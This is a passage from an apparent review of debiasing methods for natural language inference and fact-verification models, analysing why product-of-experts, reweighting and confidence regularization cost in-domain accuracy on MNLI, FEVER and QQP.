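Losses were most consistently small when the main model was a strong pretrained one. Wherever researchers ran PoE, DFL, reweighting or learned-mixin with the same kind of bias-only model on BERT and on an older network, BERT lost less, often by a wide margin. But when they used the hypothesis-only model to delete biased examples, BERT lost 19 points on MNLI and the two older networks lost about 15. It also helped if the bias-only model captured a narrow cue and little else, as the hypothesis-only model did for He and colleagues. Joint training may have helped too. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' four PoE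 results with BERT in the table include no loss above half a point, compared with PoE losses of 0.8 to 3.3 points in Clark and colleagues' and Utama and colleagues' experiments. But small losses were possible without joint training, since He and colleagues lost only 0.2 points on MNLI with a bias-only model trained beforehand. Using BERT did not guarantee a small loss, since it lost several points on QQP with both methods and on MNLI with a penalty tuned for another bias.

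## Why did in-domain accuracy fall?

Researchers have offered four explanations, and several of them can hold for the same model.

1. The cue predicts the label on in-domain test data too, so a model that stops using it gives up correct answers.
2. Debiasing reduces the influence of biased examples, which leaves the main model with less to learn from.
3. The bias-only model picks up real evidence along with the cue, and the main model learns to do without both.
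4. When the bias-only model is wrong or overconfident, the main model over-corrects and treats the cue as evidence against the label it usually goes with.

A model cannot become robust without losing the accuracy it gained from the cue. The other three losses are side effects of particular methods, and a better method might prevent them. Most published results give only the total loss, so researchers need experiments that control the cue to measure the four separately.

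### What the cue itself was worth

It is hard to measure how much a natural cue adds to a model's accuracy, because there is no version of MNLI without its cues. Clark and colleagues therefore added a cue of their own. In their Indicator data, each MNLI hypothesis starts with an extra token, "0", "1" or "2", which matches the label 80% of the time. The in-domain test set has the same pattern, and the out-of-domain test set differs only in that the token is random. For comparison, they also trained a model on data with random tokens, where there was no added cue to learn. The main model is a recurrent network similar to ESIM, and the bias-only model sees only the token.

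The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. The token is right on 80% of the in-domain examples and a third of the out-of-domain ones, so a model's in-domain and out-of-domain scores determine its accuracy when the token is right and when it is wrong.

| Training | In-domain | Out-of-domain | When the token is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
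| Ordinary | 86.49 | 69.36 | 94 | 57 |
| Reweighting | 82.74 | 75.44 | 86 | 70 |
| PoE | 81.32 | 76.27 | 83 | 73 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 77.65 | 76.77 | 78 | 76 |
| Random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 79 | 79 |

The ordinary model scored 86.49% in domain and the model without a cue scored 78.94%, so the token added about 7.5 points. Any model that ignored the token completely would lose those points and score the same on both tests.

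In domain, PoE scored 2.4 points more than the model without a cue, so it was still using the token. Out of domain, where the token is wrong two times in three, it scored 2.7 points less than that model. PoE lost 5.2 points in domain rather than 7.5 because it had removed only part of the bias. A small in-domain loss on natural data could have the same cause, so it does not by itself show that a method is good.

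Learned-mixin +H came much closer to ignoring the token, with less than a point between its two scores. It lost 8.8 points of in-domain accuracy, 1.3 more than the token had added. Lost evidence cannot explain the extra 1.3 points, since the token was the bias-only model's only input. Over-correction is also unlikely, because the model was still slightly more accurate when the token was right. The reduced training signal is therefore the most likely cause, though Clark and colleagues report only one score per method, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

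They built two other synthetic datasets. In the Excluder data, where the token usually rules out one label, the cue added 4.6 points of accuracy and learned-mixin +H lost 5.0. In the Dependent data, where a second token shows whether the first is informative, the cue added 9.0 points and the method lost 11.3. Across the three datasets, the cue accounts for roughly 80% to 93% of what learned-mixin +H lost. These cues are very strong, so the proportions may differ for natural cues. A classifier that reads only the Indicator token is right 80% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a hypothesis-only BERT on MNLI.

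### Less to learn from

Under PoE, an example that the bias-only model already gets right contributes almost no gradient. Clark et al. acknowledge that this effectively reduces the amount of training data. They write that an ideal method would stop the main model from using the cue on such examples but still make it solve them another way. He et al. give the same reason for their own in-domain losses, and add that DRiFt does not optimise accuracy on the training distribution.

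An experiment by He and colleagues isolates the effect of having less data. They put a label word and "and" in front of every SNLI hypothesis, as in "contradiction and". The word matches the correct label in a chosen share of the training examples, called the cheating rate, and is random in the rest and throughout the test set. Ignoring the word therefore doesn't lower a model's test accuracy, so any drop as the cheating rate rises must have another cause.

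Ordinary models lost little accuracy at cheating rates up to about 0.6, but about 20 points at 0.9. Models debiased with a hypothesis-only BERT lost at most about 5. He and colleagues also considered a best case, in which the bias-only model identifies exactly the examples that give away the label. DRiFt is then equivalent to deleting those examples and training normally on the rest. This did better than ordinary training, but accuracy still fell at high cheating rates. None of the remaining examples gave away the label, so the model could not have learned to rely on the added word. Its accuracy fell because it had too few examples. At a cheating rate of 0.9, about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs are left. If every example gives away its label, the debiased model receives no gradient and can only guess.

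Accuracy falls much further when He and colleagues delete every training example their bias-only model gets right. They also attribute this loss to a shortage of data, but the more likely cause is that the words point to the wrong label in every remaining example, so ESIM learned the cues in reverse. The word-vector model is right on 81.2% of SNLI's test set, so if it does about as well on the training set, deletion leaves some 100,000 pairs. ESIM, trained on those pairs, scored 22.2%, far below the majority baseline of 34.2%. Too little data should lower a model's accuracy towards the baseline, not below it.

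In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) controlled for the amount of data. Their filter, AFLite, trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and repeatedly removes the examples those classifiers predict most reliably. It cut SNLI from 550,000 training pairs to 182,000. They trained RoBERTa on the full data, the filtered data and 182,000 randomly chosen pairs, then tested each model on the HANS pairs where entailment is the wrong answer. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

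| HANS rule | All of SNLI | Random third | Filtered third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Contiguous stretch | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Grammatical unit | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

The random third did worse than the full data on all three rules, although the scores vary widely between runs. Having less data can therefore lower out-of-domain accuracy too, and a debiasing method's gain is net of that loss. Le Bras and colleagues also report that accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after filtering, but they filtered the test data as well, which made the test harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to debiasing.

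Some examples that the bias-only model gets right are still good to learn from. In *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) asked whether an ordinary BERT solves such examples in the same way as the bias-only model. To measure how much each word mattered to each model, they removed one word at a time and recorded how far the model's score for the correct label dropped. They then compared the two models' patterns on the examples that both got right. To set the threshold for counting two patterns as different, they had two people judge 1,000 examples.

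On MNLI, BERT and a bias-only model given just the hypothesis were both right on 54.8% of the validation examples, but they relied on different words in 32% of those. In one example, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly from "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. The share of correct predictions that relied on different words was about a third on FEVER with a claim-only model, and close to half when the bias-only model was a very small BERT given the whole input.

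Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that reducing the weight of all these examples wastes training data, which would affect about 18% of MNLI. They did not train a debiased model that kept the examples at full weight, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. They also caution that a model that relies on different words may just be using a different bias.

### Putting the bias-only model back

To find the source of the lost accuracy, Utama and colleagues took a BERT model they had trained with PoE on MNLI to reduce its reliance on the word-overlap cue, and combined its predictions with those of the bias-only model again at test time. In-domain accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, and accuracy on HANS fell back to its original poor level. They conclude that most of the loss was on biased examples, because PoE had weakened the training signal for solving them.

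The test supports the first conclusion better than the second. PoE trains the combination of the two models to fit the training data, so the combination should do well in domain under either explanation. If the main model had only stopped using the cue, adding the bias-only model would bring the cue back. If the main model had also failed to learn any other way of solving the biased examples, the bias-only model would hide that failure, because it gets those examples right. HANS accuracy would fall in both cases, so the test doesn't distinguish a lost cue from a reduced training signal. It does count against a general decline in the main model's ability, because the bias-only model could not have made up for such a decline on examples where the cue doesn't help.

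To separate the accuracy lost by giving up the cue from the rest of the loss, researchers need a model trained on the same amount of data without the cue. Clark and colleagues' random-token model provides this comparison for synthetic cues. On the Indicator data, the cue could not explain 1.3 points of the loss. No such comparison exists for word overlap in MNLI, where Utama and colleagues ran their test.

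### Losing real evidence along with the cue

A premise about a dog and a hypothesis about a cat give some real evidence of a contradiction, even without word order. If a bag-of-words model picks up that evidence, PoE leaves the main model little training signal for learning it, and the main model then makes its predictions at test time without it.

The SNLI results from He and colleagues fit this account. The table shows how many points of in-domain accuracy each main model lost with each of the three bias-only models.

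| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT's loss | ESIM's loss | Decomposable Attention's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hypothesis only | 61.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Hand-crafted features | 76.7 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Sums of word vectors | 81.2 | 6.1 | 25.7 | 22.7 |

The drop in in-domain accuracy seems to depend more on what information the bias-only model uses than on how many examples it gets right. Accuracy fell further when the bias-only model was more accurate, which is also consistent with a reduced training signal, since a more accurate bias-only model takes weight away from more examples. But the bias-only model using word vectors was right on only 4.5 percentage points more of the data than the one using hand-crafted features, and ESIM's drop in accuracy was nearly three times as large.

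He and colleagues add that a weaker main model can learn less beyond what the bias-only model already covers. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it is close to a bag-of-words model. On a stress test with added negations, debiasing it with the word-vector model cut its F1 score for contradiction from 47.3 to 21.4, while BERT's score rose slightly, from 81.1 to 81.7. BERT could evidently still recognise contradictions by other means. Limited capacity does not fully explain the losses, though, because ESIM uses word order and still lost more accuracy than Decomposable Attention on SNLI.

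The cheating experiment offers a more direct comparison between a bias-only model that captures only the cue and one that captures more. Models debiased with the hypothesis-only BERT scored lower overall than the best-case model, which was trained on everything except the examples that gave away their labels. He and colleagues attribute the gap to legitimate features that the hypothesis-only model had captured and that the debiased models could not fully learn. However, SNLI's hypotheses have cues of their own, such as "nobody" for contradiction, which also predict labels in the test set. The best-case model could use these cues, but the debiased models had learned to avoid them. Some of the gap therefore comes from losing these cues rather than legitimate features, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

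### Over-correction

Under PoE, the main model learns the true probability of each label divided by the bias-only model's probability. If the bias-only model is too confident, the division overcorrects. In Clark and colleagues' Dependent data, for example, 80% of the pairs end in "0", and in these the first token of the hypothesis matches the label nine times in ten. The other 20% end in "1", and their first token is random. The bias-only model is given only the first token, so it relies on that token equally in both groups.

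When the marker was "1", the token was random, so the main model should have given the label named by the token an average probability of 33%. With PoE, it gave that label 22.5%, because it was compensating for the bias-only model's expected error. Learned-mixin is meant to prevent this, and with it the average was 34.5%.

On the Dependent data, however, PoE scored 84.98% in domain, 6.1 points more than the model without a cue, so these data don't show that over-correction lowers in-domain accuracy. The formula for the best main model suggests why PoE scored higher. The bias-only model would give the token's label a probability of about 79% on every pair. If the main model could see only the two added tokens, it would settle on about 6% for that label when the marker is "1", and on about 55% when the marker is "0", because the bias-only model is not confident enough on those pairs. PoE would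 then over-correct on a fifth of the pairs and still follow the cue on the rest. Out of domain, PoE did worse than the model without a cue, scoring 71.85% compared with 78.86%.

Xiong and colleagues worked out exactly when the division costs in-domain accuracy. Take two labels, and let $P$ be the true probability, given the whole input, of the label that is more likely in domain. Let $b$ be the bias-only model's probability for the same label. The debiased model chooses that label when

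$$\frac{P}{b} > \frac{1-P}{1-b}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad P > b.$$

It therefore departs from the best in-domain answer whenever the bias-only model is more confident in that answer than the whole input justifies.

This condition covers both the lost cue and over-correction. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the cue and the rest of the input are independent given the label, and the bias-only model's probabilities are exactly right. Then $b$ exceeds $P$ only if the rest of the input points to the other label and the cue outweighs it. In these cases, the debiased model follows the rest of the input, as researchers intend, and is wrong whenever the cue points to the correct label.

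An overconfident bias-only model adds errors on examples where the cue and the rest of the input support the same label. For example, if the cue alone makes contradiction 70% likely and the whole input makes it 80% likely, the main model gives contradiction a probability of 63% when the bias-only model is calibrated. If the bias-only model instead gives contradiction a probability of 90%, the main model gives it only 31% and picks the wrong label, although nothing in the input supports that label.

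To test this, Xiong and colleagues calibrated their bias-only models before training BERT. They used the temperature method and Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and so can correct each label separately. The table gives their PoE results, averaged over five runs, with in-domain accuracy first and challenge-set accuracy second.

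| Bias and challenge set | Ordinary training | PoE | PoE, temperature | PoE, Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap in MNLI, HANS | 84.2 / 61.2 | 82.8 / 68.1 | 83.9 / 69.1 | 84.1 / 70.7 |
| Hypothesis cues in MNLI, hard subset | 84.2 / 76.8 | 83.2 / 79.4 | 82.9 / 79.6 | 82.7 / 79.4 |
| Claim cues in FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 87.1 / 56.5 | 84.0 / 62.0 | 82.0 / 63.3 | 87.1 / 65.9 |

For word overlap, calibrating the bias-only model removed most of the in-domain loss. The loss fell from 1.4 points to 0.3 with a temperature and 0.1 with Dirichlet calibration, and neither lowered accuracy on HANS. With inverse reweighting, the loss fell from 1.7 points to 0.6 and 0.5, respectively. The temperature result is cleaner evidence because a temperature changes only how confident the bias-only model is. Dirichlet calibration also raised that model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, so part of its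 benefit may come from this improvement.

For cues in the hypothesis, calibration slightly increased the loss of in-domain accuracy, from 1.0 points to 1.3 and 1.5. The theory predicts this, because the hypothesis-only model had been underconfident. Calibration made it more confident, so PoE removed more of the cue. However, the differences are barely larger than the variation between runs.

Xiong and colleagues also set the overlap model's temperature by hand, from 0.7 to 1.5, and in-domain accuracy rose as the bias-only model became less confident. This result alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because a high enough temperature makes the bias-only model's output uniform, and PoE then becomes ordinary training. The explanation is convincing because the fitted temperature restored in-domain accuracy and kept the gain on HANS.

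The FEVER results are harder to interpret. Temperature scaling made the loss of in-domain accuracy worse, while Dirichlet calibration eliminated it. Xiong and colleagues leave FEVER out of their check of the in-domain theory because its training and development sets have different label distributions. But their scores may help explain why Utama and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues disagree about PoE on this dataset. Utama and colleagues' two scores are each within a point of those Xiong and colleagues got without calibration, using the same kind of claim-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' two scores are each within a point of those Xiong and colleagues got with Dirichlet calibration. This supports the conjecture that the two bias-only models differed in quality, but confirming it would require measuring the calibration of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' model.

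### When most of the data is biased

The loss of in-domain accuracy also depends on how much of the dataset a model can solve from the cue alone. Utama and colleagues found that their overlap model was right on almost 80% of the QQP training examples. It gave the right label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. PoE also lowered in-domain accuracy more on QQP duplicates (7.6 points) than on MNLI overall (1.5 points), though it raised accuracy on QQP non-duplicates by 1.0 point.

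The gap between 53% and 12% probably overstates the difference between the datasets. QQP has two labels and MNLI has three, so a model with no information gives each label a probability of 0.5 on QQP and 0.33 on MNLI. Clark and colleagues' version of the overlap model always gives neutral and contradiction the same probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. If Utama and colleagues' version works the same way, it can give the correct label a probability above 0.8 only on entailed pairs, which make up about a third of MNLI.

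Several of these losses in accuracy are larger when more of the training examples are biased. The cue predicts more of the answers, so a model loses more accuracy when it stops using the cue. More examples also lose most of their influence on training. Nearly 200,000 of QQP's more than 400,000 pairs would still fall outside the confident group, so training probably lacks particular kinds of example rather than examples overall. Only duplicates lost in-domain accuracy under PoE, and most duplicates share many words, so PoE reduces their influence most.

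Adding examples without the bias does not necessarily help. Utama and colleagues gradually added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data and kept about 10,000 for testing. Ordinary BERT became better at recognising non-duplicates in PAWS and slightly worse at recognising duplicates. PoE made both changes larger. Its accuracy reached 93% on non-duplicates but fell by up to 40% on duplicates, as the model largely switched from answering "duplicate" by default to answering "non-duplicate".

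A similar pattern appears without any bias-only model. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B-vision-instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B-instruct. It varied the share of training examples built around a misleading correlation from 0% to 100%, then tested the models on types of correlation they had not seen in fine-tuning. As the share rose, both models did better on examples with misleading correlations and worse on ordinary ones. The training did not reduce the weight of any example, so the fall on ordinary examples is more consistent with the models giving up shortcuts they had relied on, or coming to distrust them even where they were right.

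### Does a robust model have to lose accuracy?

The most accurate predictor on in-domain data uses every cue that helps predict the label, including those that will fail elsewhere. If a cue changes the best answer on some in-domain examples, a model that ignores it must do worse on them. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes this as a conflict between robustness, which requires the same answer when an unstable correlation changes, and in-domain accuracy, which improves when a model uses every correlation. The paper proposes separating causal mechanisms from spurious associations and judging models by their accuracy after unstable correlations change. This gives a principled reason to prefer the robust model, but it doesn't recover the lost in-domain accuracy.

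The conflict disappears if the rest of the input determines the label, because the cue then adds no information. In Belinkov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, the label depends only on whether two letters match, and their debiased model scored 100% on both tests. More generally, a cue can raise accuracy only by correcting errors the model makes without it, so a model that scores 79% without the cue could gain up to 21 points, while one that scores 95% could gain at most 5. This may be one reason why strong pretrained models lost less accuracy than older networks. In Clark and colleagues' experiments with word overlap, for example, PoE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points and their recurrent network's by 2.1.

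Even an ideal reader would probably score below 100% on natural language inference. Xiong and colleagues cite studies showing that people disagree about many of the labels. When the sentences leave the answer open, a cue such as "nobody" can still help a model guess which label the annotator had in mind. A model that ignores the cue loses that accuracy, however well it understands the text.

Removing a cue can lower a trained model's accuracy even where it should not lower an ideal predictor's. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, studied noiseless linear regression with more parameters than training examples. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly in this setting, and the training method's built-in preferences determine which one it finds. Khani and Liang prove that, because of those preferences, removing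 a spurious feature can lower accuracy even in a balanced dataset, where each target value occurs equally often with each spurious feature. The removal can also make the model more vulnerable to other spurious features.

They found the same effects in non-linear models, on datasets of toxic comments and celebrity faces. They also showed that another procedure, robust self-training, can remove the feature without lowering overall accuracy, so some of the loss comes from how researchers remove a feature, not from its absence. Their proof doesn't directly apply to ensemble methods such as PoE, which leaves the feature in the input and changes only how the main model learns to use it.

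### The avoidable part of the loss

For word overlap in MNLI, most of the loss looks avoidable. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, calibrating the bias-only model with a single temperature recovered about 1.1 of the 1.4 points lost with PoE. A rough count from the dataset supports this. McCoy and colleagues found only 2,419 training pairs in MNLI where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, or about 0.6% of the total. If the share is similar in the test data, a model that got all of those pairs wrong would lose only 0.6 points, less than half of the loss with PoE. This isn't a strict limit on the loss, because the bias-only model also uses partial overlap, which affects many more pairs.

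The artificial tokens gave the opposite result, with the cue itself accounting for at least four fifths of learned-mixin +H's accuracy loss. The two findings are compatible because a token that matches the label in 80% of examples determines many answers, while complete word overlap is rare in MNLI. A robust model must give up more accuracy when the cue changes the best in-domain answer more often.

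The cause of the loss is least certain for cues in the hypothesis. PoE still lost 1.3 to 1.5 points on MNLI with a calibrated bias-only model, so overconfidence can't be the main reason. The hypothesis-only model captures both annotators' habits and real information about what the hypothesis means, and it also reduces the influence of many examples that BERT may solve properly. The remaining loss could come from the lost cue, lost evidence, a reduced training signal or some mixture, and the available experiments on natural data can't separate these. In experiments by He and colleagues, MNLI accuracy fell by only 0.2 points with a hypothesis-only BERT. Unless their debiased model kept more of the cue, this suggests that much of the loss for hypothesis cues is avoidable too.

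## Can a different training target keep in-domain accuracy?

PoE and reweighting reduce the influence of biased examples. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues instead keep every example at full weight and change the main model's training target. Their method, confidence regularization, teaches the main model to give the right label with less confidence when the cue alone is enough to label an example. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by eight points with no loss on MNLI. It did worse on question pairs, and later tests found smaller gains.

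### Flattening the teacher's probabilities

Training takes four steps.

1. Train a teacher, which is an ordinary BERT, on the full dataset, and record its probabilities $r_k$ for each training example.
2. Train a bias-only model and record the probability $b_y$ that it gives to the right label. Utama and colleagues call this number the bias weight.
3. Flatten the teacher's probabilities by raising them to the power $1 - b_y$ and rescaling them to sum to one:

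$$t_k = \frac{r_k^{\,1-b_y}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,1-b_y}}.$$

4. Train a new BERT, the main model, on these soft targets with the loss $-\sum_k t_k \log p_k$.

Training one model on another's output is called distillation, or self-distillation if both have the same architecture. The exponent has the same effect as a temperature of $1/(1-b_y)$, so each example gets its own temperature. Unlike learned-mixin +H, the method has no strength setting to tune.

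In the earlier example, the hypothesis contains "not" and the right label is contradiction. If the teacher gives entailment, neutral and contradiction the probabilities (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), a bias weight of 0.9 makes the exponent 0.1 and the target about (0.30, 0.30, 0.40). With a bias weight of 0.4, the target is about (0.13, 0.13, 0.74). In an anti-biased example with a bias weight of 0.05, a teacher probability of 0.90 for the right label falls only to 0.89 in the target.

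The main model still learns the right label from a biased example because flattening keeps the labels in the same order, so contradiction stays first if the teacher ranked it first. Utama and colleagues argue that this gives the main model enough incentive to learn from every example. However, the incentive is no stronger than under PoE. At the start of training, when the main model gives each label a probability of one third, the gradient on the contradiction score is 0.07 with the flattened target and 0.10 with PoE.

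The two methods differ more in which main model minimizes the training loss. Under PoE, the best main model divides the true probabilities by the bias-only model's, which can make a wrong label the most probable. Under confidence regularization, a main model that matched its targets exactly would choose the teacher's label on every training example, so it doesn't have to lose in-domain accuracy. But it would also repeat the teacher's mistakes on anti-biased examples. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on a challenge set, which depends on how the less confident targets affect the model's answers to unfamiliar sentences.

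A model that can use only the cue shows why a gain is plausible. Suppose again that 90% of the pairs with "not" are contradictions, and that the teacher always gives the right label a probability of 0.90. Averaged over these pairs, the target is about 0.37 for contradiction and 0.32 for each of the other labels, so the cue retains little value. The same model would give contradiction 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.33 after PoE. A more confident teacher leaves more of the cue in place. If it gives the right label 0.99, the average target for contradiction rises to 0.41.

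### Results on inference and fact verification

Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times per setting and used a bias-only model suited to each challenge set. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent, first with ordinary training and then with confidence regularization. For QQP and PAWS, each figure is the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

| Tests | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Cost | Gain |
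|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 84.3 → 84.3 | 61.1 → 69.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| MNLI, MNLI-hard | 84.3 → 84.6 | 76.8 → 78.3 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 85.8 → 86.4 | 57.9 → 60.5 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| FEVER, second symmetric set | 85.8 → 86.4 | 64.4 → 66.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| QQP, PAWS | 90.5 → 88.3 | 53.4 → 55.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Confidence regularization's strongest result is on HANS. PoE gained about as much there in the same experiments, but it lost 1.5 points on MNLI and its HANS scores varied about twice as much between runs. Most of confidence regularization's gain came from two of the three HANS rules. Accuracy rose by 13.8 points where the hypothesis copies a contiguous stretch of the premise and by 9.3 where it copies a grammatical unit, but by only 0.9 where it merely reuses the premise's words.

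For cues in the hypothesis, the gain was half of PoE's 3.0 points. Utama and colleagues also submitted a single model to the official MNLI test sets. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the matched set and rose by 0.9 on the mismatched one, so a small loss remains possible.

On FEVER, confidence regularization improved all three scores, but simple reweighting by telltale phrases did slightly better on both symmetric sets and lost very little in-domain accuracy. Confidence regularization therefore had a clear advantage over PoE on this dataset and a much smaller one over the older reweighting method.

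The method also improved the main model's calibration. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points on the matched MNLI development set and from 8.5 to 5.6 on the mismatched one. PoE reduced it only to 7.7 and 7.6, and learned-mixin increased it. Because ordinary BERT was overconfident and the soft targets directly lower its confidence, the improvement is unsurprising and is weak evidence that the model reasons differently.

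### Where too few examples were free of the bias

Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on QQP, from 88.4% to 85.0% on duplicates and from 92.5% to 91.5% on non-duplicates. On PAWS, it raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8% to only 19.8% and lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9% to 91.0%. PoE lost more accuracy in domain (3.3 points) but gained 7.1 points on PAWS, so confidence regularization had the worse trade-off here.

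Utama and colleagues attribute this to the large share of biased examples in QQP, which left most soft targets close to uniform. With two labels, a bias weight of 0.8 lowers a teacher's probability of 0.90 to 0.61. The formula also flattens targets when the bias-only model has learned nothing. Such a model gives the right label a probability of one half on QQP and one third on MNLI, which would lower a teacher's 0.90 to 0.75 and 0.77 respectively. With PoE, the same model would have no effect on training.

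Bias-free examples helped confidence regularization more than they helped PoE. With all 2,500 PAWS pairs added to the QQP training data, confidence regularization reached 77.05% on PAWS, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT, and shifted less than PoE towards answering "non-duplicate". If these test pairs have the same mix of labels as the Quora part of PAWS, always answering "non-duplicate" would score about 69%. Ordinary BERT would then be less than three points above that baseline, and confidence regularization about eight points above it.

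However, someone who has such examples may do better by collecting more of them than by debiasing. Zhang and colleagues had trained an ordinary BERT with about 12,000 added pairs, and it scored higher on PAWS than either model, though on a different test set.

### What produced the gain on HANS?

Confidence regularization combines self-distillation with a correction for bias, and Utama and colleagues tested the two parts separately. In one version, they trained the main model on the teacher's unflattened probabilities. In the other, they used ordinary labels and weighted each example by the flattened probability of its correct label, divided by the sum of these probabilities over the batch.

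| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation alone | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting alone | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Self-distillation alone raised HANS accuracy by 3.3 points and reweighting alone raised it by 4.2, and both kept in-domain accuracy. The two gains sum to 7.5 points, close to the full gain of 8.0. The exact contribution of each part is uncertain, because Utama and colleagues don't report how much these two versions varied between runs, and ordinary BERT's HANS accuracy varied by 1.1 points.

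Self-distillation uses no information about word overlap, yet it accounts for about two fifths of the gain on HANS. Utama and colleagues attribute this to regularization, because soft targets make a model less prone to overfit in general. Part of the gain is therefore probably not debiasing in the strict sense. The comparison with PoE is also uneven, because the PoE model learned from ordinary labels without a teacher. Self-distillation might have helped PoE too, but the ablation doesn't include that combination.

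The reweighting was much milder than Clark and colleagues'. In the running example, the biased pair gets a weight of 0.40 and the anti-biased pair 0.89, compared with 0.10 and 0.95 under Clark and colleagues' formula. A model that could use only the cue would still predict contradiction with about 80% confidence under the milder weights. This suggests that in-domain accuracy held up at least partly because the correction was mild, and that soft targets are not the only way to preserve it.

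### Should biased examples lose influence at all?

Confidence regularization flattens the training target for biased examples, so it still treats them as suspect. Amirkhani and Pilehvar question this assumption, because BERT often relied on different words from the bias-only model. They argue that a biased example does no harm as long as the main model bases its answer on something other than the bias. In such cases, confidence regularization would needlessly lower the model's confidence.

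On FEVER, and on MNLI with a hypothesis-only model, BERT was most likely to use different words from the bias-only model when the evidence supported the claim or the premise entailed the hypothesis. For contradictions, it mostly relied on the same cues. Amirkhani and Pilehvar therefore suggest taking the label into account, for example by down-weighting supported claims less.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, turned the idea into a training method. During training, they measure how much each word contributes to the prediction of the main model and of the bias-only model. They then compute the similarity $\rho$ of the two patterns, which lies between 0 and 1, and mix two losses:

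$$L = \rho^{*} L_{\text{PoE}} + \alpha\,(1 - \rho^{*})\, L_{\text{CE}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The adjusted similarity $\rho^{*}$ is close to $\rho$ when the combined prediction is right and close to 1 when it is wrong. If both models reach the right answer from the same words, the example gets the PoE loss and loses most of its influence, but if they reach it from different words, the example gets mostly the ordinary loss.

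Averaged over six runs, the method kept BERT's accuracy on FEVER about the same (85.2% before, 85.5% after) and raised its accuracy on the symmetric pairs from 56.5% to 67.0%. On MNLI, in-domain accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.8%, while accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 68.1%. Modarressi and colleagues nevertheless describe in-domain accuracy as maintained.

A simpler comparison suggests that the similarity measure contributed only part of the benefit. With a fixed mix of PoE and ordinary loss, BERT scored 83.3% on MNLI and 66.6% on HANS. With PoE alone and the same small bias-only model, it scored 81.1% and 68.0%. Adding some ordinary loss therefore raised MNLI accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered HANS accuracy by 1.5. Adding the similarity measure as well recovered those 1.5 points on HANS but lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.5. On FEVER, it raised accuracy on the symmetric pairs by 1.8 points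 and lowered in-domain accuracy by 0.6, both within the variation between runs.

### Does the no-cost result hold up?

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence regularization with PoE and reweighting, using the same bias-only model for all three. That model was TinyBERT, a very small BERT that sees the whole input, rather than a model of one known cue. The SNLI challenge set was the Scramble Test, which reorders words to mislead models that rely on word overlap. The table gives in-domain accuracy first and challenge-set accuracy second.

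| Tests | Ordinary | Reweighting | PoE | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 84.2 / 61.2 | 82.6 / 66.2 | 81.6 / 67.3 | 84.2 / 64.9 |
| SNLI, Scramble Test | 90.6 / 72.7 | 86.4 / 80.3 | 83.7 / 79.5 | 90.6 / 83.2 |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric | 87.1 / 56.5 | 83.5 / 61.6 | 82.2 / 62.2 | 85.3 / 59.7 |

Confidence regularization again kept in-domain accuracy on MNLI and also on SNLI, where PoE lost almost seven points, but lost 1.8 points on FEVER. It gained 3.7 points on HANS, less than half the gain Utama and colleagues reported and hardly more than they got from self-distillation alone. The Scramble Test result is promising, but scores on that test varied by four to seven points between runs.

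The choice of bias-only model may explain some of the difference. TinyBERT does not target word overlap specifically, which would weaken the correction that HANS tests. On FEVER, where BERT and TinyBERT differed most in the words they relied on, TinyBERT's bias weights may have flattened many targets that needed no correction. Consistent with this, Modarressi and colleagues found that, with their fixed mix of losses, a claim-only model gave better average scores than TinyBERT on both FEVER and the symmetric pairs.

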